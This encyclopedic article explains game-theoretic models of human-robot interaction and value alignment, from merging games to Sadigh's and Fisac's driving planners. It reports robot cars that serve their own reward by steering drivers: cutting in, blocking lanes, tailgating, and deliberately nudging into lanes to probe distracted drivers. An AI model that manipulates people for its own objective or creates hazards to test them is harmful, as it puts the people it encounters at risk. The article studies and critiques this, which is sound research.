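# Game-theoretic models of human-robot interaction and value alignment

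## How a person and a robot can be modelled as players in a game

Game-theoretic models of human-robot interaction treat a person and a robot as players whose results depend partly on each other's actions. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Roboticists took it up because a robot that treats people as moving obstacles tends to do badly near them. Such a self-driving car may wait forever for a gap that a human driver would have opened for it. Researchers also use game theory to study value alignment, the problem of making a robot pursue what the people it serves want or value. A robot cannot observe those wants directly, so it has to infer them from what people do, and people may act differently because a robot is watching.

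### The parts of the model

The roboticist Anca Dragan stated the model in a general form that covers most of the later work. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) starts from a state $x$, which describes the world, the robot and the person at one moment, for example their positions and speeds. A separate parameter, introduced below, describes what each of them wants. The robot picks an action $u_R$ and the person picks an action $u_H$, and the two actions together move the world to its next state.

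Each player has a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every combination of state and actions. The number is the player's payoff, and higher is better. (Some authors write costs instead, which are payoffs with the sign reversed.) Over a stretch of time from $0$ to $T$ the person's payoffs add up to

$$R_H(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H;\theta_H)=\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_H(x^t,u_R^t,u_H^t;\theta_H),$$

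and the robot has a sum $R_R$ of the same form with its own parameter $\theta_R$. The robot's action appears inside the person's payoff and the person's inside the robot's, which is why neither can plan alone. The reward parameter $\theta_H$ stands for what this particular person wants, for instance how much a driver minds braking compared with arriving late. In general neither player knows the other's parameter.

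The last parts of the description are what each player knows and the order in which the players move. Both matter more than they seem to, as a small example shows.

### A merging game

A robot car wants to move into a lane where a human driver is approaching. The robot can merge or wait. The driver can yield, by slowing down, or hold speed. Suppose the payoffs are these, with the robot's first in each cell:

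| | Driver yields | Driver holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot merges** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Robot waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If both players push on, they crash, and if both give way, the gap goes unused. If only one gives way, traffic flows and the player who goes first gains more.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff when the other player's action is taken as fixed. For the driver,

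$$BR_H(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R,u_H).$$

Here the best response to a merging robot is to yield (1 beats −10), and the best response to a waiting robot is to hold (3 beats 0). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other:

$$u_R^*\in BR_R(u_H^*),\qquad u_H^*\in BR_H(u_R^*).$$

The merging game has two such pairs in plain actions, merge-and-yield and wait-and-hold. Neither player gains by departing from either of them alone.

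The game also has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. If the driver yields with probability $q$, merging earns the robot $3q-10(1-q)$ on average and waiting earns it $1-q$. The robot is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at $q=11/14$. The game is symmetric, so the robot also yields with probability 11/14. They crash with probability $(3/14)^2=9/196$, or about one time in 22, and with probability 121/196 both yield and nobody uses the gap. Each player's expected payoff is 3/14, well below the 1 that even the less favoured player gets in the other two equilibria.

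Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of best responses against it and shows that some combination belongs to its own set. The equilibrium need not be unique. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called a game solvable only if players can combine their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. In one of the paper's unsolvable examples, both players receive 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. The merging game is unsolvable for the same reason. It has one equilibrium where the robot merges and the driver yields, and another where the robot waits and the driver holds speed. If the robot merges and the driver holds speed, each has chosen an equilibrium strategy,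 but they crash.

One way out is to let somebody go first. In a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published the idea in 1934, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees this and responds. With the robot as leader, the equilibrium is

$$u_R^{S}\in\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\,u_H^{*}(u_R)\big),\qquad u_H^{*}(u_R)\in BR_H(u_R).$$

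When the follower has several equally good responses, the usual definition assumes it picks the one the leader prefers. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) also adopts this definition. If the robot commits first, it predicts how the driver will respond to each move. If it merges, the driver yields and the robot gets 3. If it waits, the driver holds and the robot gets 1, so it merges. If the driver commits first and the table stays the same, the same reasoning leads the driver to hold and the robot to wait, and the driver gets the 3.

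Leading never hurts in a two-player game of this kind. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as the same player's payoffs in the simultaneous game. The follower has no such guarantee, but in the merging game the follower's payoff of 1 is still much higher than the 3/14 from the randomised equilibrium, so both players benefit from having an order, whoever leads. Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions fail with three or more players, as on a busy motorway.

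Commitment is a demanding assumption, though, because the leader must be unable to take the move back and the follower must see it. A car with its front wheels over the line comes close to meeting both conditions, unlike one with only its indicator on. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) had two simulated cars approach an intersection, each choosing a new acceleration every tenth of a second by looking 1.5 seconds ahead. When both used a Nash controller and started from rest, both yielded, so they avoided a collision but neither had right of way. Giving them different starting speeds, or making one the leader and the other the follower, was enough to produce a passing order. The researchers then made both cars leaders. In the table above this would be a crash, but in the simulation one car gave way, probably because "leader"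 was only an assumption inside each planner, which the car could abandon a tenth of a second later when the predicted penalty for a collision rose. An assigned leader also yielded in some cases when the other car had a head start.

### People who mostly choose well

So far the driver has been a perfect calculator. Most of this literature uses a softer assumption, the noisily rational person, for whom better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes occur:

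$$P(u_H\mid x,u_R,\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta R_H(x,u_R,u_H;\theta)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta R_H(x,u_R,u';\theta)}}.$$

Many papers call this Boltzmann rationality, after a formula of the same form in physics. $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) describes a person with $\beta$ near zero as picking at random and one with $\beta$ going to infinity as a perfect optimiser. Dragan's version leaves $\beta$ out, which amounts to setting it to 1. The value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

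The choice of $\beta$ can decide what the robot does, even when the payoff table and the order of moves stay the same. In the merging game with the robot leading, a driver with $\beta=0.2$ who sees the robot merge fails to yield about 10% of the time. Merging is worth 1.70 to the robot on average and waiting is worth 0.65, so the robot should merge. At $\beta=0.1$ the driver fails to yield about 25% of the time. Merging is then worth −0.25 on average and waiting 0.57, so the robot should wait.

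*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a reason to use an exponential rather than another curve that rises with payoff. Suppose we know only that a person's average reward falls short of the best possible by some amount $\epsilon$. Of all the ways of choosing that fit this fact, the one with the highest entropy is the most spread out and builds in no further assumption. It is given by the formula above, with $\beta$ falling as $\epsilon$ grows. This is a good argument for using the formula by default, but it does not show that people's mistakes follow it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes an equally intuitive alternative that marketing researchers use widely. In that model, a person always picks the best option according to their current values, but those values vary randomly from one occasion to the next.

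Noisy rationality also lets a robot run the calculation backwards. If wants make some actions likelier than others, then actions are evidence about wants. The robot keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible value of the reward parameter, and after seeing an action it applies Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,P(u_H\mid x,u_R,\theta).$$

Say the robot has only switched on its indicator, and considers two kinds of driver equally likely. For an easygoing driver, slowing down to make room has a payoff of 1 and keeping speed a payoff of 0. For a hurried driver, slowing has a payoff of −2 and keeping speed 0. With $\beta=1$, the easygoing driver slows with probability $e/(e+1)\approx0.73$ and the hurried one with probability $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+1)\approx0.12$. The driver slows. The robot's belief that this is an easygoing driver rises from 0.5 to

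$$\frac{0.5\times0.73}{0.5\times0.73+0.5\times0.12}\approx0.86.$$

If the driver had kept speed, it would have dropped to about 0.23. This is a simple example of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is roughly optimal for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead learns behaviour from a given reward function.

The accuracy of this inference depends on the robot's assumptions about how people choose. If drivers are much noisier, with $\beta=0.25$, the same slowing down should move the belief only to about 0.60, and a robot that assumed $\beta=1$ would be far too confident. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found in experiments that overestimating $\beta$ is particularly harmful to the robot's inferences, and that estimating $\beta$ along with the reward avoids much of this harm,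 even for several kinds of systematic bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) studied people who err systematically, such as short-sighted people who ignore later consequences. Treating them as noisy led to very poor inferences, both in abstract planning problems and in a driving simulation. A robot that knew the person was short-sighted but misjudged the degree still did much better than one that assumed noise.

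Developers also use this formula to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard practice still uses one fixed $\beta$ for all feedback.

### Why not let the person solve the whole game

Dragan gave three reasons not to model the person as someone who works out an equilibrium of the full game and plays their part in it, though this is the obvious model once the players, payoffs and beliefs are defined.

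Solving the game takes too much computation. For a small one-shot game, the difficulty depends on which equilibrium one wants. Bošanský and colleagues report that a leader's best commitment can be found in polynomial time, while finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method. The leader's problem also becomes hard in games that unfold over time with chance events or hidden information. Robots must deal with continuous motion and a deadline. Even the simplified leader-follower form requires solving one optimisation inside another in real time, and *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, still lists this computational burden among the method's main drawbacks.

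The computational objection applies to general games, but a well-behaved task can avoid it. Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, built a wrist exoskeleton that repeatedly computes a Nash equilibrium with its wearer during a movement. They could do this because they chose quadratic costs and approximated the motion as linear around a known path, which reduces finding the equilibrium to integrating a set of equations backwards in time. The controller also estimates the wearer's cost parameters from recent movements, and interaction stayed stable across 30 participants.

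Dragan's next reason is that the game will have many equilibria when the two reward functions differ, and a robot that computed them all would still not know which one the person had in mind. The merging game already has three. One response, used in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020), is to treat the choice of equilibrium as another hidden fact about the person and infer it from behaviour.

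The last reason is that people do not make everyday decisions this way, and the evidence for this has become much stronger since 2017. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people in 2,416 different two-by-two games, the same format as the merging table. They scored each theory on a scale where 0% means predicting no better than random guessing and 100% means predicting as well as a neural network trained on the data. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model of people who think one step ahead, make noisy choices and dislike risk scored 82%. The score rose to 97% when the noise and depth of reasoning could vary with the difficulty of the game.

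A person who thinks one step ahead chooses a best response to an opponent who picks at random. In the merging game, this person yields, because yielding averages a payoff of 0.5, compared with −3.5 for holding. If the robot reasoned the same way, it would wait too, and this outcome is not an equilibrium.

I would not carry the 24% straight over to the road, and nor does the experiment ask anyone to. -->

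The participants played each game without practice or feedback and against a new opponent every time, whereas drivers have years of practice. People can come much closer to the theory when they get feedback. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had 20 people move a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible, while a hidden machine adjusted its own action to reduce its own cost function. When the machine adjusted slowly, play settled at the Nash equilibrium. When it adjusted fast, play moved to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, even though nobody had announced an order of moves. A fast machine stays at its best response to whatever the person does, so a person trying to shorten the bar is in effect solving the leader's problem.

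Roboticists have mostly responded to Dragan's three reasons by using simpler models of the person. The simplest assumes that both players have the same reward function, which reduces the game to making one joint plan. People depart from that plan immediately, but a robot can adapt by continually replanning. In a study Dragan describes, with 234 online participants, teams finished a shared route-planning task significantly faster with a replanning robot than with one that kept its first plan. Another model assumes that the person treats the robot's plan as fixed and computes a best response to it. Some self-driving cars use this model to account for a driver's reaction when they plan.

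### Leading is one thing, being served another

The terms leader and follower describe who commits first and who responds, not whose interests the outcome serves. For example, suppose the robot still leads in the merging game, but its payoffs are replaced with the driver's. Merging now earns the robot 1, because the driver yields, and waiting earns it 3, because the driver holds. The robot therefore waits, which gives the driver the best result in the table even though the robot moves first.

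The reverse arrangement appears in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026), which models a blind person with a guide dog. The person leads by proposing a step, and the dog follows by obeying or refusing. The dog makes the final decision because only the dog can tell harmful steps from harmless ones. It earns 1 for refusing a harmful step and loses 1 for refusing a safe one. Hornig and Mirsky showed that optimal play reaches the goal if a safe route exists. But the dog's payoff depends only on the person's safety, not on reaching the goal. This allows what they call safety traps, which are regions from which no harmless step leads to the goal. There, the dog can keep collecting payoffs for refusing harmful steps while the person makes no progress.

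A robot can also know what someone wants without helping them get it. The robot that became 86% sure a driver was easygoing can use that belief to cut in. For value alignment, the robot's own payoff has to depend on the person's reward parameter. Dragan argued that a robot meant to help someone should optimise for what that person wants, and treat any reward function its designers wrote down as fallible evidence about it. Assistance games adopt this idea fully. Both players' payoffs come from the person's reward function, which only the person knows. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises a separate objection, that a reward function cannot capture everything a person values.

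Models of a person and a robot differ in who moves first, whose payoff counts, what each player knows, and whether the encounter repeats.

The order of moves is often a modelling choice. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) notes that people and robots act at the same time in practice, but it splits each interaction into turns, with the robot moving first. How much each player's payoff counts can also vary. The exoskeleton of Hafs and colleagues has a setting that runs from 0, where the robot spares its own effort, to 1, where it spares the wearer's. Sparing effort is only one of the wearer's interests, and a patient who needs to rebuild strength may be better off with a lower setting.

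Either the person or the robot can be the one who knows more about the objectives. In an assistance game, the person knows the reward parameter and the robot has to learn it. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) studies the opposite case, in which the robot knows both objectives and the person knows only their own.

Repetition changes the value of a move. In a single merge, a driver who yields gets a payoff 2 lower than by going first, and the choice has no later consequences. A driver who meets the same kind of car every morning and has noticed that it backs off when challenged has a reason not to yield.

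## A self-driving car that plans for how a driver will react

A driver who treats a robot car's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it is much easier to predict than one who also considers how the car will react. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that assumes the first kind of driver and tested it in a driving simulator. The planner treats the other driver's path as dependent on what the car does, rather than predicting that path and staying out of the way.

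The planner learns a reward function for the driver in advance from recorded driving. On the road, it predicts the driver's best response to each plan the car might follow, then chooses the plan with the best predicted outcome for the car. The car executes the first action of the plan, checks where both cars now are, and plans again. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes these steps in detail.

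### Learning a driver's reward function

At each moment the driver's payoff is a weighted sum,

$$r_H(x,u_R,u_H)=w\cdot\phi(x,u_R,u_H).$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of features that the researchers chose by hand. They measure how close the driver is to the edge of the road and to the middle of a lane, how far the speed is from the limit, whether the car points along the road, and how near the other car is. The weights $w$ serve as the reward parameter $\theta_H$. A driver in a hurry, for example, has a large weight on speed and a small one on nearness to other cars.

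To find the weights, Sadigh recorded one person driving in the simulator among automated cars that followed preset routes. Sadigh then applied inverse reinforcement learning to whole trajectories, which assumes a noisily rational driver and picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. That probability depends on everything the driver could have done instead, which is too much to compute exactly, so Sadigh used an existing approximation. It requires the recorded driving to be only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would have improved it.

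The planner then used these weights for every driver the car met. The thesis acknowledges that this relies heavily on treating all drivers as alike.

### One optimisation inside another

The car plans a short sequence of actions $\mathbf{u}_R$, covering the next $N$ time steps. For any such plan, the predicted driver does

$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R)=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H}R_H(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H),$$

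and the car chooses

$$\mathbf{u}_R^*=\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R}R_R\big(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H^*(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R)\big).$$

This is the Stackelberg game from the merging example with the robot as leader, except that the players now choose steering and acceleration instead of whether to merge or wait. The planner also models the driver as perfectly rational when predicting their actions, although it models them as noisily rational when learning the weights.

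Trying every plan is impossible, so the planner starts from one plan and improves it in small steps, following the gradient of the car's reward:

$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}.$$

The term $\partial R_R/\partial\mathbf{u}_R$ is the direct effect of changing the plan. The product is the effect that works through the driver, which Sadigh's later work calls the influence term. It contains $\partial\mathbf{u}_H^*/\partial\mathbf{u}_R$, the rate at which the driver's best response changes with the car's plan. This rate is awkward to compute because $\mathbf{u}_H^*$ is the result of an optimisation and has no formula to differentiate.

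Implicit differentiation solves this. At the driver's best response, no small change helps the driver, so

$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\big(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H^*(x^0,\mathbf{u}_R)\big)=0.$$

This holds for every plan, so its derivative with respect to $\mathbf{u}_R$ is also zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial\mathbf{u}_H^2}\frac{\partial\mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial\mathbf{u}_R}+\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial\mathbf{u}_H\partial\mathbf{u}_R}=0.$$

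Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial\mathbf{u}_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial\mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial\mathbf{u}_H\partial\mathbf{u}_R}.$$

The matrix in brackets measures how quickly the driver's payoff falls when the driver moves away from the best response. The mixed derivative measures how much the car's action changes the driver's incentives. A driver who would lose a lot by changing course will therefore respond only a little.

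A small example shows what the influence term does. Let $h$ be the driver's speed, with 1 as the speed the driver prefers, and let $r$ be how far the robot intrudes into the driver's lane. The driver's reward is

$$R_H=-(h-1)^2-(h+r-1)^2.$$

The driver wants to keep to speed 1 but also to slow down as the gap narrows, and the best compromise is $h=1-r/2$. The formula gives the same rate of change for the response: the second derivatives are −4 and −2, so the rate is $-(-4)^{-1}(-2)=-1/2$.

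Suppose the robot's reward is

$$R_R=-(h-0.8)^2-0.1r^2,$$

so it does best if the driver slows to 0.8, and it pays a small cost for intruding. A robot that treats $h$ as fixed at 1 sees only the cost and picks $r=0$. A robot that puts $h=1-r/2$ into its own reward gets $-(0.2-r/2)^2-0.1r^2$, which is highest at $r=2/7$, or about 0.29. The driver then slows to about 0.86. At $r=0$ the direct effect of intruding is zero and the influence term is 0.2, so influence is the robot's only reason to move over.

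The derivative describes small adjustments and needs a smooth reward function. It would not help in the merging table, where the driver's best response jumps from holding speed to yielding. A search that moves in small steps can also settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but worse than a very different one.

Replanning after every action doesn't quite fit the model, which assumes that the driver treats the car's whole plan as fixed, even though the car may drop the rest of it after one action.

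### The car serves its own reward

The car maximises its own reward and uses the driver's reward function only to predict what the driver will do. In the example, intruding raises the car's payoff from −0.04 to about −0.011 and lowers the driver's from 0 to about −0.041. The driver responds as well as possible, but would have been better off if the car had stayed in its lane.

In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh calls the model a leader-follower game and describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. It can be safer because neither the car nor the driver gains from a crash, and the car's reward includes a penalty for collisions. When their interests conflict, such as over who goes first, the model favours the car.

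Dragan describes a case where the same nested calculation helps the person. A robot hands objects to people, who tend to take an object in whatever way is comfortable at first, even if they must later twist an arm to put it down. The robot's reward is the person's comfort over the whole task, so it predicts this short-sighted grip and holds the object so that the same grip will also be comfortable when the person puts it down.

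### Merging ahead, blocking lanes and backing up

Sadigh tested the planner with ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years' experience. The drivers controlled the other car with a steering wheel and pedals, in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the robot car's reward covered ordinary goals such as avoiding collisions and making progress. In the experimental conditions, the researchers added a term that rewarded a particular effect on the driver, without specifying how the car should produce it.

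| Effect added to the car's reward | What the car did | What drivers did, compared with the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| The driver goes slower | Merged in front of the driver | Drove more slowly: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| The driver moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes, leaving a third open | Moved to the intended side: F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| The driver crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first more often: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

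These statistics measure how clearly the effects stand out from ordinary variation, not their size. In the slowing-down scenario, real drivers slowed considerably, as intended, but did not match the simulated driver that followed the model exactly.

The car reverses because backing up makes it safer for the other driver to go, the model predicts that the driver will therefore go, and the added term rewards the car when that happens. Nobody programmed the car to reverse as a signal, but a human driver would probably read the move as a courtesy. The same calculation also produces a much less courteous manoeuvre, blocking two lanes.

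The study compared two reward functions, so it shows that the car can push people in a direction its designers choose, but not how much the driver model adds when the car is simply trying to get somewhere. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues address that question in a poster about the same work by comparing two lane changes. A car that models the driver's response merges ahead and predicts that the driver will brake, while one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind. The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), also reports that a car with the driver model is more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles.

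A test with ten people in a simple simulator cannot show that this approach is safe on a road. According to the thesis, real use would need more emphasis on safety, a longer planning horizon and better models of users.

### Probing a driver to see who is paying attention

The plan backfires if the driver isn't looking. In the speed example, suppose the robot intrudes by 2/7 and a distracted driver stays at speed 1. The robot's payoff is about −0.048, worse than the −0.04 it would get by staying in its lane, and the driver's payoff falls to about −0.082. So the robot needs to know what kind of driver it is dealing with.

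The car would learn little by waiting and watching, because attentive and distracted drivers behave much the same on an open road. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had the car act in a way that would reveal the difference. They modelled an attentive driver with the learned weights and a distracted driver with a lower weight on avoiding collisions. In the speed example, cutting the weight on the term $(h+r-1)^2$ from 1 to 0.1 changes the driver's best response from $1-r/2$ to $1-r/11$. If the robot stays in its lane, both drivers go at speed 1 and it learns nothing. If it intrudes by 2/7, the attentive driver slows to 0.86 and the distracted one only to 0.97.

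The car holds a belief $b$ about which kind of driver it faces. Entropy measures how uncertain that belief is:

$$H(b)=-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log b(\theta).$$

With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two types has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 86% to 14% has about 0.58 bits. The car's reward at each step is the drop in entropy plus its ordinary reward, with a weight $\lambda$ on the latter:

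$$r_R=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}}.$$

To evaluate a plan, the car predicts how each type of driver would respond, computes the belief it would hold after observing that response, and averages the entropies of these beliefs, weighting each driver type by its current probability. The search uses the same gradient as before.

In principle, the car could make this trade-off better by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a one-player planning problem in which part of the state is hidden, in this case the driver's type. It would then probe only when it expected the information to help more than the probing hurt. Solving the POMDP exactly is computationally infeasible for continuous driving, so the researchers rewarded information directly and chose $\lambda$ by experiment. This reward gives the car some incentive to probe even when the answer would not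 change its plans.

Three probes emerged in simulation: the car nudged into the driver's lane on a highway, braked in front of a driver behind it, and inched forward at an intersection. The researchers then tested the probes with eight people aged 21 to 26, who either paid attention to the road or played a game on a phone. Averaged over probing and non-probing cars, the car assigned a probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. Probing made the estimate significantly more accurate for both attentive and distracted drivers. It also led the car to move back into its own lane, brake less sharply, or back away from the intersection when the driver was distracted.

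This design is risky because the car's nudge creates a small hazard to test whether a driver is distracted, and distracted drivers are the least able to respond. Keeping collision avoidance in the reward reduces this risk, but the researchers list safe exploration as an open problem. They had not tested whether people accept being probed, and they note that probing may make a defensive driver aggressive, which would change what the car is measuring.

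The model of distraction also matters for value alignment. It represents inattention as a lower weight on avoiding crashes, even though a driver looking at a phone still cares about avoiding them. The lower weight may predict the driver's speed well enough, but a robot that treated it as the driver's actual preference and acted on it would be making a serious mistake.

### Steering people towards a revealing choice

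Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, apply the idea to tasks with many possible goals. Someone making pancakes and someone making muffins both start by mixing batter, so an observer learns little about which they are making until the next step, which reveals a lot. The researchers use the term "critical decision point" for a state in which different goals call for different next actions.

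For each goal $g$, the robot has a collection of plausible ways to pursue it. Averaging over these gives $\bar\pi_g(a\mid s)$, the probability that a person with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The score of a state is the total disagreement between goals,

$$M(s)=\sum_{i<j}D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot\mid s),\,\bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance between probability distributions. One option is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences. While both cooks are certain to go on mixing, the distance is 0. Suppose that once the batter is ready, the pancake cook reaches for a frying pan with probability 0.9 and a muffin tin with probability 0.1, and the muffin cook does the reverse. The distance is now 0.8. The robot looks several moves ahead and picks actions that bring such states closer while still making progress on the task. By mixing the batter itself,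 for instance, it could bring the choice between pan and tin forward.

Ghose and colleagues argue that the earlier information-gain method makes a robot take many wrong actions in shared work, because it seeks information without fully considering whether its actions fit the person's goal. They compared it with their own method in a cooking task with up to 30 meals, both in simulation and with a physical robot. Their robot inferred the person's goal earlier and more accurately. Their method depends on a given list of candidate goals, on people who keep the same goal throughout, and on players who take turns, which suits cooking better than motorway driving.

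They also used the method in hide-and-seek, where the robot is the seeker. The robot caught the hider sooner by steering them towards critical decision points than by exploring at random or moving closer whenever they were in view. The method reveals the person's goal in both settings, but the robot uses that knowledge to give better help in the kitchen and to catch the person in hide-and-seek.

### Planning more than a second ahead

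Overtaking takes several seconds, so a car that plans only a fraction of a second ahead may never start to overtake. Planning further ahead takes more computation and makes the model of the driver less believable, because a driver can guess where a car will be in half a second but can't see what it plans to do five seconds from now.

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) split the problem into two levels. Sadigh, Sastry and Dragan, who had worked on the 2016 planner, also worked on this paper.

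The upper, strategic level plans 5 seconds ahead in half-second steps. It uses only the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed, and the lateral position of one or both cars. This makes the game small enough to solve on a grid. The full description has eight dimensions, and dividing each into just 20 values would give 25.6 billion states. The simplified grids have about 74,000 and 227,000 states.

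At each step the robot acts and the driver responds as a noisily rational person who can see that action and the current state. The planner works backwards from the end of the 5 seconds, where the remaining value is zero:

$$V_k(s)=\max_{a_R}\sum_{a_H}P_k(a_H\mid s,a_R)\big[r_R(s,a_R,a_H)+V_{k+1}(s')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The probabilities $P_k$ come from the driver's own long-run payoffs, which the planner computes in the same backward pass. The robot still leads, but it commits to one action at a time instead of a whole plan. Both players can react to what has happened so far and anticipate each other's later reactions.

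The lower level, called tactical, uses a realistic model of the cars but plans only half a second ahead. It adds the strategic value of the state in which that half second ends:

$$\max_{\mathbf{u}_R}\;\sum_{t=0}^{M}r_R(x^t,u_R^t,u_H^t)+V\big(g(x^M)\big),$$

where $g$ converts the detailed state to the rough one. The strategic value tells the short-range planner which positions are good to be in. Fisac and colleagues computed it in advance and stored it in a table, so the car only has to look it up.

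In simulation, the half-second planner on its own merged slowly when it started ahead of the other car. When it started behind in the next lane, it passed but never merged, and when it started behind in the same lane, it accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. The two-level planner completed all three manoeuvres. One version reached 39.94 metres per second to overtake, almost 5 above its target speed. Another version first tailgated the other car, because the strategic game predicted that the driver might move over, and changed lanes only if that failed. Fisac and colleagues point out that solving a game doesn't in itself make a car aggressive, since how it drives depends on the objective the designer gives it. Their test car's objective included a preference for being ahead of the human.

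To test whether the longer view was the whole explanation, the researchers extended the short-range planner to 2 seconds and started its search from several different manoeuvres, which made it too slow for real-time use. It still failed to overtake. When the driver ahead held a slow, constant speed, it braked abruptly and stayed behind, because at every moment it predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible over the next second. The driver in the model knew the car's plan in advance and made room for it, but the driver on the simulated road did neither. The failure therefore came at least partly from assuming that the driver sees the plan and accepts it.

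The other result is directly relevant to the 2016 method. Fisac and colleagues had left the influence term out of the short-range planner, so at each step of its search the planner treated the driver's predicted trajectory as fixed, then updated the prediction. In the speed example, a robot that plans this way stays at $r=0$. When they put the term back, both versions of the two-level car tried to merge before they had passed the other car, and collided with it. One version was just as aggressive when overtaking. The term made no difference in other situations and also takes a lot of computation, so they recommended omitting it in these scenarios. The car still accounts for its influence on the driver through the strategic value, in which the driver responds to what the car is doing and doesn't have to foresee its plan.

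Whether the car overtook also depended on its confidence in its model of the driver. In the strategic game, it overtook when the rationality parameter $\beta$ was 1 but stayed behind when $\beta$ was below 0.3, because an unpredictable driver made a collision more likely.

All the drivers in these tests were simulated, and they accurately predicted the car's path for the next half second. The tests are good evidence that assuming a driver is a pure follower can cause a crash, since one counterexample is enough. They are much weaker evidence that the two-level planner would be safe with people. A real driver may also try to lead by speeding up to close the gap before the car can use it.

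Both planners handle one other driver at a time, and the computation needed for the strategic game grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, reduce this computation by using a graph of who affects whom to select a few road users as players. In simulated intersection crossings, their car less often waited or yielded unnecessarily than one that played a separate game with each road user.

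Intersections are still difficult for self-driving cars on real roads. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes cars that stop at a four-way intersection, set off at the same moment as another car, and stop again, leaving human drivers unsure whether they are going. It suggests that timing is part of the difficulty, because people read a slight movement or slowing as a signal and respond very quickly.

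## Cars that count other people's interests

A car that plans as a leader can predict that a driver will brake for it. If its objective covers only its own trip, it has a reason to cut in. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, argued that a selfish objective did little harm while cars only predicted people and kept out of their way, but that it matters more as planners get better at using people's reactions. They added a penalty to the car's objective for the inconvenience it causes others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, instead used a measure from social psychology of how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff.

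### A penalty for getting in someone's way

Sun and colleagues work with costs instead of payoffs. The car minimises

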